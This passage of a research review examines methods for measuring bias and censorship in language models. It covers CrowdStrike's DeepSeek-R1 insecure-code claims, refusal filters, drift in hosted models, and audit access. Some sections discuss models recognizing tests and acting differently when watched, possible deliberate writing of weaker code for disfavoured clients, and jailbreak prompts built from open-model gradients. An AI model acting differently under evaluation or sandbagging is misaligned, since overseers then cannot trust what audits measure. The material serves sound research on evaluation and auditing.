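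A simple test of 27.2% against 19%, with 250 replies for each, gives p = 0.03. This would be reasonable evidence if CrowdStrike had chosen the Tibet prompt in advance, but the p-value is far above the corrected threshold. If every version had a true rate of 19%, the worst of the 120 would still typically reach about 25%. CrowdStrike says several triggers had statistically significant effects but doesn't mention a correction. A test that accounts for the shared tasks could give a somewhat different p-value.

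The choice of baseline matters too. Tibet adds 4.4 points to the rate for an industrial control system alone, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.26). The increase for the Islamic State is much larger, but hostility to that group is not specific to China. R1 also refused 61% of requests on the group's behalf, so the 42.1% rate covers only the tasks it did not refuse, which may have been harder to do securely.

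Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most striking results, because it reports a rate for control systems in Tibet but none for Tibet in general, Taiwan or Hong Kong. CrowdStrike also reports no rates for Western models' code with the trigger words. Without those rates, readers can't tell whether R1 reacts to Chinese political taboos or whether most models write worse code for unusual clients.

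Publishing all 121 rates for every model would answer much of this criticism. A follow-up could also test the few strongest-looking triggers on new tasks. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% requires about 1,000 replies per version under the corrected threshold, but only about 400 for a single trigger chosen beforehand.

Two other searches show how selective reporting could mislead. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B write code for users with different demographic profiles. A security scanner flagged 48 problems in the code written without a profile and between 34 and 71 in the code written with one, depending on the profile. The study found no systematic pattern, but reporting only the worst profile would have suggested a 48% increase in flagged problems. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested whether 46 models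 treat topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party differently. With eight prompts per condition, the effect seemed widespread. With 32 prompts, it remained in only a few Chinese models.

### Attempts to repeat the code result

The researcher gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding, all with two of its prominent triggers or stronger anti-government prompts:

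- 20 tasks with five replies each, scored from 1 to 5 by a language model
- the same approach with a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw
- general programming problems, to check whether R1's overall ability fell
- 282 items from CyberSecEval 4, a published security test that uses a code scanner instead of a language model as the judge

None showed a noticeable difference. In the general programming problems, R1 began to refuse only when the prompt described the client as affiliated with a Falun Gong terrorist group, which seems inconsistent with the 45% refusal rate CrowdStrike reported.

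These attempts are weak evidence against the original result because most were too small. A real rise from 19% to 27.2% would go undetected about 70% of the time with 100 replies per condition, and about a third of the time with 282. In one experiment, 85% of the code counted as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz counted scores of 3 or more as vulnerable, while CrowdStrike doesn't state its cut-off, so the two rates may not measure the same thing.

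*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested a related question on a larger scale and with better controls. The researchers asked seven models, including R1, to write code for eight sectors such as energy, defence and nuclear power. They made 5,355 requests and checked the code with two scanners. One set of prompts changed only the terminology, for example replacing "database" with "patient DB", and a placebo set used online shops and online education.

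| Prompt | Code flagged as vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 14.0% |
| Sector terminology only | 13.2% |
| Full sector context | 11.4% |
| Placebo sectors | 10.5% |

None of the eight sectors differed significantly from the neutral prompt, even without a Bonferroni correction. The small overall drop came from two types of vulnerability, and for one of them the full sector prompts had also changed the task. Human reviewers found vulnerabilities in 24 of 90 programs from categories where the scanners had flagged nothing, but these missed flaws were no more common in programs written from the sector prompts.

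SecDrift didn't test political triggers, so it can't settle the dispute about Tibet or Falun Gong, but it does make a general effect of industrial clients less likely. R1's measured security also depends heavily on the test. The share of vulnerable code was 1.8% in SecDrift, 19% in CrowdStrike's baseline and about 85% in gersonkroiz's. R1 produced code for only 43% of SecDrift's prompts, perhaps because it sometimes reached the limit of 2,048 tokens per reply while still reasoning.

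### Refusals in the weights and refusals in the service

Political censorship is easier to study than insecure code because researchers can often tell where it happens. A service can block a question before the model sees it, or delete an answer after the model writes it. Training can also make the model itself refuse or give an official line.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied censorship trained into R1. They collected questions on 96 sensitive topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and removed any that at least one of three other models treated as unsafe. They added this filter because o3-mini-high had refused about 83% of the prompts in an existing dataset on Chinese political topics, and many of those prompts asked for something harmful. They then kept about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable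 to China in 97.3% of these, and openly refused the other 2.7%. Because the dataset contains only censored prompts, it can't show how often R1 censors questions in general. The censorship persists when people run the model on their own computers, so the company's servers can't be the only cause.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the filters that companies add. In March 2025 they asked five chatbots 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and decrypted the traffic between the browser and the server.

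| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

When a user asked who leads China, Qwen's model answered Xi Jinping, but the service replaced the answer with a content warning. The model itself did answer, so a researcher who ran similar weights locally might see no censorship. Blocks on questions were very consistent across the five runs, but blocks on answers varied, probably because the model worded its answer differently each time.

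Testing a model through an API, without access to the server, gives less certain evidence. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 to comment on 646 topics through DeepSeek's API. Twelve requests (1.9%) returned an error or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), R1 reasoned about the topic and then gave an answer that contained none of its keywords. The error message, "Content Exists Risk", points to a filter. The irrelevant answers could come from the weights or from a step that DeepSeek applies after the reasoning. CrowdStrike saw a similar break between reasoning and answer in the raw model, which makes the weights a plausible source.

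The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models refused more often when the setting was China, and the pattern also appeared among open-weight models. The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request could help people organize than on whether it criticized the government, even for peaceful rallies supporting the government. This is strong evidence of a specific political pattern, because only the setting or purpose changed. But Liu and colleagues can't separate the effects of the weights from those of the service.

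In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) found that filters in Chinese models blocked 0.08% of attempts to answer questions about companies' annual reports, and that refusals depended as much on how a model was accessed as on which model it was.

Even when a model is run locally, copies stored in different numerical formats can behave differently. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) used an automated search to find topics refused by a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776, which Perplexity presents as uncensored. A copy that stored each parameter in 8 bits refused ten groups of topics that the 16-bit copy answered. Perplexity's own API used the 8-bit version and showed similar censorship. A study of local weights should therefore record their numerical format as well as the model's name.

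Counting only refusals can also miss censorship in the form of slanted answers. Across three generations of Qwen models, Frank found that refusals fell from 25% to zero while the average slant towards official Chinese positions reached the top of the scale. A single language model scored the slant, so the exact scores are uncertain, but R1's stock answers also show that tests that count only refusals can miss censorship.

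### Searching for reasons that models leave out

A list of triggers written by people contains only what those people suspect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* automated the list as well as the tests. Its authors, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, looked for factors that change a model's decision but that the model doesn't cite in its chain of thought. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The search works as follows:

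1. A language model reads 30 varied applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the factor and one that removes it. Another model discards factors whose versions differ in other ways, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.
3. The tested model decides on both versions, and the search applies McNemar's test to the results.
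4. The search drops a factor if the model gives it as a reason in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.
5. The remaining factors must pass a Bonferroni-corrected threshold. The search starts with a small sample and doubles it at each stage, with a stricter threshold early on so that repeated checks don't create extra false alarms.

Besides race and gender, the search found factors that earlier hand-designed tests had not covered. In loan decisions, signs of good English raised approval by 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points in three models, and a formal tone raised it by 3.3 and 4.4 points in two. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish by 4.0 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. When given two versions of one applicant with different religions, it treated the same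 level of debt as a decisive problem for one and as acceptable for the other.

To check the search, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalize particular factors, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. When they repeated the loan search on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds, gender appeared in all five runs and English proficiency in four, and no factor's effect changed direction between runs.

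These checks show that the search can find real biases, but because all 80 planted cases contained a bias, they don't measure how often it flags a factor with no effect. The correction keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5% within one search, but seven models and three tasks make 21 searches, so about one could still contain a false alarm. The study also reports that only 67% of the detected biases have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, which is surprising for results that passed a much stricter test, unless the intervals ignore the pairing.

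A factor that the model doesn't mention isn't necessarily unfair. Good English may matter for some jobs, and the researchers leave that judgement to the user. A model may also be unfair even when the search flags no bias, because the search excludes influences that the model openly cites and can't test factors that the first model never proposed. The study also describes a related method by Lai and colleagues, which starts from known biases in models that grade other models' answers, such as a preference for long replies, and uses the grader's mistakes to find similar biases.

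### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. This is a particular problem for trigger searches because their prompts can be strange. A request to write code for a cybersecurity company run by the Islamic State looks more like a test than real work. If R1 reacts to that strangeness, a researcher could mistake the reaction for political bias.

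Researchers can look for signs that an open-weight model recognises tests by recording its activations on prompts from tests and from ordinary use, then checking whether a probe can tell the two sets apart. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) did this for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families. It found that recognition increased predictably with model size. It excluded Qwen models because their results were anomalous, and linked the anomaly to earlier reports that their training data contained test questions. The trend may therefore be less regular across open-weight models as a whole.

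Contamination makes the measurement ambiguous, because a model trained on a benchmark may represent its questions as familiar without inferring anything about its own situation. The probe could also respond to style, much as the first CogBias probes responded to an instruction. A later study, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), found that the layers where this information appears change with model size, so probing only one layer could make a model seem less aware than it is. The study leaves open the link between what a probe can detect and how a model behaves.

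A trigger search can control for the model recognising the test by including a placebo prompt that is as odd as the political one but politically neutral, such as one about a control system run by a society of medieval re-enactors. If a well-tested probe for such recognition gives both prompts similar scores, but only the political one leads to worse code, recognition is unlikely to explain the difference.

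## What closed APIs hide and what open weights leave unsettled

The studies of political refusals found that a chatbot service can block an answer its underlying model would give. Michaelov and colleagues treat this as part of a larger problem with closed models. Versions change or disappear, outsiders can't separate a model from the software around it, and companies withhold information that many experiments need. Open weights remove most of these obstacles, but only when the researcher controls how the model runs.

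### Versions that change or disappear

Other researchers can check a finding about a model only if the model's name still refers to the same version. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could recognize prime numbers, in which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Those versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

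Newer models disappear quickly too. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and OpenAI set August 10, 2026 as the shutdown date for its chat version. Some names don't refer to a fixed model. The name "chat-latest" points to the latest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records three updates to it between June and October, so a paper that gives only that name doesn't identify which model was tested.

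OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version. But the only name it lists is "gpt-6-astra", which has no date, unlike older names such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". OpenAI may never change the model under this name, but if it did, a researcher couldn't tell from the name.

A service can also change while its weights stay the same. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's replies worse. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. They went undetected for weeks, and an experiment run in that time would have measured the effects of the faults along with the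 model's own behaviour.

### The system around the model

A closed service may add a hidden system prompt, filters, web search, hidden reasoning and a memory of the user's earlier conversations. If a chatbot rejects a stereotype, the cause could be the model's training, a sentence in the hidden prompt or a filter that replaced the original answer. Tests of explicit bias on closed models therefore can't show whether a rejection comes from the model's weights. Hidden prompts also weaken comparisons between models, because two companies' prompts may differ more than their models do. Michaelov and colleagues name Claude as one of the few closed models whose developer publishes any of its system prompt.

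Closed APIs can also hide the sampling method. A setting called top_p restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.98, an answer with a probability of 0.01 may never appear, however often the researcher repeats the question. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that the API used to reject any top_p value except 0.98 for some models. The user suspected that it now accepts other values but ignores them. Outsiders cannot check this directly.

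### The loss of log-probabilities

Some tests, such as CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, need the probabilities a model assigns to sentences that the researcher chooses. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that returns probabilities for tokens the user chooses. Asking a model which of two sentences it prefers is not equivalent, because it measures the ability to answer questions about language, which favours larger and more heavily tuned models. It also lets a tuned model recognize a stereotype and reject it.

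Access to the most likely tokens has also shrunk. The table combines OpenAI's changelog with the record Hsiao (2026) compiled in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

| Model | Release | Most tokens listed at each position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5, under some settings |
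| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5, under some settings |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | None |
| Claude, all models Hsiao checked | – | None |

Researchers may not have been able to rely on even "5, under some settings". In the forum thread, users of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 received the log-probability of the sampled token, but got server errors when they asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later obtained 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4.

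Companies have a reason to restrict access to log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that used them to recover part of a closed model's design, including one of its layers.

Users can't choose GPT-6 Astra's temperature, turn off its reasoning or fine-tune it, which rules out several other methods too. Without temperature zero, matched-pair experiments become less sensitive. Suppose a model approves an application 90% of the time, whichever name is on the application. If its replies are independent, the two decisions will still differ in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). These random differences favour neither name on average, so McNemar's test remains valid, but the researcher needs many more pairs to detect a real effect.

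One substitute is to ask the model how confident it is. Hsiao asked models to judge whether texts met a standard, such as agreeing with their source, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. An improved prompt told the model it had been overconfident in the past and asked it to argue both sides before deciding. This reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on a set of fact-checking tasks by 4.5 percentage points in older models and 3.1 in newer ones. On another dataset, Hsiao compared stated confidence with log-probabilities in four GPT models. In the newer two, stated confidence performed better on the more subjective questions.

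This makes stated confidence useful for grading, where researchers can check it against a human rating or a known answer. It is a poor substitute in research on bias, where the aim is to measure how strongly a model leans towards Mr. X, not to estimate whether that preference is correct. Instructing the model to argue both sides could also change that preference. Models often reject stereotypes in direct questions but follow them in indirect tasks, so their own accounts of their biases are unreliable evidence.

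### Which questions a closed model can answer

Michaelov and colleagues set out which research goals each kind of model can serve. The last column adds an example of each from research on bias and decisions.

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that something can happen | Yes | Yes | Claude 4 Sonnet accepts one applicant and rejects another with the same résumé |
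| Generate ideas that others can verify | Yes | Yes | A model proposes hidden factors in loan decisions, and researchers test them |
| Evaluate a model | Only if the version is fixed | Yes | A word-association score |
| Compare models | Only if the researcher can also separate each model from its system | Yes | Racial gaps in interview approvals across 14 models |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if the company also provides the necessary information | Yes | Estimating risk aversion from portfolio choices |
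| Explain behaviour from internal activity | No | Sometimes, but it may also require training data or code | Activation patching, steering or tracing a bias to a stage of training |

For the three middle goals, Michaelov and colleagues describe closed models as sufficient "only in principle", because they know of no company that guarantees the conditions. That standard is too strict for some purposes. If a closed model favours one group by 12 points in thousands of matched pairs, the result is good evidence about the product on that date, even if nobody can say which component caused it. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, or about the same product a year later.

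Sometimes the closed product is the right thing to study. Hundreds of millions of people use these systems, and a researcher who wants to know how chatbots affect them should test the ones they use, including the hidden prompts and filters. Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models in research on social effects and possible harms, as long as the researchers explain why they needed one.

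### Hosted open-weight models

Many researchers send prompts to a company that hosts open-weight models instead of running the models themselves. Vedula and colleagues did this for the larger models in their study of implied group membership. Evidence from these hosting services contradicts Michaelov and colleagues' claim that such services solve the versioning problem.

In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each of which is one model at one provider. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. To detect a change, they compared two neighbouring windows of 24 readings. For each token i, they calculated its average log-probability in the earlier window, a_i, and in the later one, b_i. The size of the change is

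S = (1/n) × sum over n tokens of |a_i − b_i|.

A change counted only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the count leaves out many smaller changes.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
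| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic and DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. If all the models from OpenAI, xAI and Azure were closed, the rates were about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year for open-weight models and 0.3 for closed ones. The provider seems to matter as much as the type of model. One of the changes affected GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure, while OpenAI's own endpoints showed none.

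These changes are only suspected, since no provider confirmed them. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Some of the changes may have been harmless. At Chutes, one model's tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a small change to the tokenizer. Other changes could have come from new software, different processors, a compressed copy of the weights or a different model.

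The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues detected changes from text alone. It used prompts for which two tokens were almost tied as the most likely reply. At temperature zero, a model may return either token when such a prompt is repeated, but a slight change to the model usually makes it return the same one every time. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one case, in which the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a model twice the size.

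A study that used a hosted copy of Mistral 7B could therefore have tested two models under one name. Unannounced changes might also explain some odd results, such as GPT-OSS-120B's very different approval rates in two runs of the interview study.

Published weights do at least let a researcher check a service against a local copy. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in four steps:

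1. They sent 100 ordinary prompts to the service and collected one reply to each.
2. They generated 100 replies to each prompt with the local copy.
3. They scored every reply by how highly the local model ranked its tokens, and found where the service's reply fell among the 100 local ones.
4. They checked whether these positions were spread evenly from lowest to highest, as they should be if the two models are the same.

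Across 500 repetitions for each service, the test detected a difference for Llama 3.2 3B 96% of the time at Nebius and 99% at Novita. When the same model ran on another type of processor, the test detected a difference only 9% of the time, not far above the 5% expected by chance. The test can't show whether the providers had compressed the model, used other settings or formatted the prompts differently.

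### Variation on a researcher's own computer

Running a model locally fixes its weights, but the same weights can still give slightly different answers. One cause is limited numerical precision. Many models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, where many logits lie, neighbouring values are 0.125 apart. If the logits for "Yes" and "No" both lie in this range, the probability of "Yes", normalised over the two answers, can be 0.706 or 0.731 but nothing in between.

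Rounding could hide or exaggerate the gap in the earlier example, in which a model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.73 for one applicant and 0.71 for another. Researchers can calculate the final layer in 32-bit numbers, which removes the last rounding step but not the earlier ones. They can also average over many pairs so that rounding errors partly cancel.

Batching, which saves time by processing several prompts together, is another cause. The size of the batch can change the order in which a processor adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. Near 1, bfloat16 values are about 0.008 apart. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.003 again still gives 1. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, which brings the total to about 1.008 when added to 1. Processors usually add in a more precise format, which reduces these differences but doesn't eliminate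 them.

These differences are often too small to notice, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. Chauvin and colleagues gave nine open-weight models, each with at most 9 billion parameters, 20,000 very short prompts three times at temperature zero, mixed with other traffic. Depending on the model, between 105 and 1,182 prompts (0.5% to 6%) produced more than one first token. Prompts in real experiments are longer, so the rates may differ. Still, temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical replies, and in a long chain of thought, one different token can change everything after it.

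Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, makes larger changes but is popular because it saves memory. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3.8 27B needs about 14 gigabytes instead of 54. In three small models, Zhu and colleagues could often detect 4-bit copies from ordinary conversations but mostly missed 8-bit ones. An 8-bit copy can still differ on particular subjects, as R1-1776's refusals showed, and a test on everyday prompts would probably miss such a difference.

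A change in formatting can be mistaken for a change in the model. When Zhu and colleagues compared Mistral 7B with a copy hosted by Hugging Face, a rival test that compares text letter by letter detected a difference every time. The hosted copy left out the space at the start of each reply, and restoring it reduced the detection rate to 21%. The chat template, which adds markers around a user's message, can also change the prompt the model receives. Qwen2.5's template, for instance, inserts a short system message if the researcher doesn't write one. Two laboratories could therefore use the same weights and the same question but give the model different prompts.

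Michaelov and colleagues recommend that researchers record where and when they downloaded the model, keep a copy in case it disappears, and publish their code along with details of the software and hardware. The numerical format and the full text of the prompt, including template markers, belong in the same record.

### How much access auditors need

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that testing a closed system's inputs and outputs isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so rare failures are easy to miss. A system might also pass a statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test could train the model to pass it without fixing the cause. With access to the weights, auditors can use the model's gradients to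 search for harmful prompts, examine its internal activity and retrain it to see whether unwanted abilities return.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter conservative and liberal users differently. Black-box tests can only collect examples of how it responds. If a classifier couldn't identify from the model's activations which kind of user was present, they argue, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both alike. This is sound, since a model's output can't depend on information it doesn't represent. But a user who writes "I'm a conservative" will almost always leave a trace in the activations, so the classifier would usually succeed, and the mortgage study showed how hard it is to draw conclusions about decisions from such a trace.

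Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum necessary. They say only the trained model provides conclusive evidence about how a system behaves, because the same training data, procedure or architecture can produce very different models. Black-box tests examine the system people will encounter, can cover situations that haven't happened yet, and reveal less about trade secrets and private data. A regulator can also apply one standard test to many systems, even after a developer changes the architecture.

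They go too far in writing that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. A provider that recognizes an auditor's prompts could route those prompts to a better model. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary conversations in their test partly to prevent this. A model might also recognize the audit itself, and the provider could change the system a week later.

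The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always sufficient, and Casper and colleagues object only to relying on output tests alone. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggested that the right level of access depends on the claim being tested. An auditor who wants to know whether a screening tool rejects more women needs many realistic applications and the employer's actual settings. The auditor has good reason to ask for the weights if the question is why the tool rejects them, or whether a rare phrase would trigger the same behaviour.

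Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose an auditor has only 100 matched pairs, and four decisions favour men while two favour women. This is far too little evidence to show bias, and too little to rule out a gap of several percentage points. The tool passes if the law presumes that it is fair, but fails if the company has to prove it. Having to prove fairness gives the company a reason to offer more access.

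The main objection to deeper access is that the model could leak. Casper and colleagues propose three safeguards. Auditors could run their analyses through an API that doesn't let them copy the weights, work in a secure room at the company, or sign confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. A secure API is hard to design, however, because apparently harmless results, such as weights multiplied by activations, might let someone reconstruct the parameters. Such access remains uncommon, as *Frontier AI Auditing* noted.

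Laws on audits often focus on outcomes. Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year. Cen and Alur explain that the auditor must compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The auditor must use records of real applicants unless there are too few, and may not infer an applicant's missing race or gender. The rules don't require matched pairs or access to the model's internals, so an audit can meet the legal standard without showing whether a gap comes from how the tool treats gender or from differences in qualifications.

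### From open models to closed ones

Michaelov and colleagues note that open weights can't guarantee that a test measures what it is supposed to. The word-association tests had this problem because "black" has a double meaning.

Model size also limits how far the findings generalize. Most research on logits and activations uses models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, and a few studies reach about 70 billion. The leading open-weight models are far larger, and the most capable models are closed. A mechanism found in a small model may work differently in a much larger one, or may not exist there.

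Results also vary between models of similar size. Steering by race had asymmetric effects in Gemma and Qwen, but in opposite directions, and instruction tuning strengthened stereotypes about professions in some models and weakened them in others. Even two OpenAI models had very different bias scores on ImplicitBBQ. If open-weight models differ this much, one of them can't stand in for Claude or Gemini.

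Some properties carry over from one model to another. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers used the gradients of open models to build prompts that broke the safeguards of GPT-4 and Claude 2. Finer details seem specific to each model. In the 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues, a prompt that produced a near-tie at one provider was more likely to do so at another provider of the same model, with an odds ratio of 2.40. Between different models, the ratio was 1.07, which is almost no relationship. These results are consistent with models sharing broad weaknesses but not the exact balance between two answers. However, they come from very different tests, and neither test concerns bias.

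A more reliable way to use open models is to turn an internal finding into a prediction about outputs, then test that prediction on the closed model. Hsiao, for example, tested whether stated confidence would also be useful in closed models after research on open-weight models suggested that it draws on more than token probabilities. The hiring studies could do the same. The edits by Karvonen and Marks suggested that open models infer race from an applicant's college. If GPT-4o does this too, any gap between applicants from different colleges should shrink when the application also states their race, because the college then adds little information about it. That result would support the same explanation for GPT-4o, although a different internal process could also produce it.
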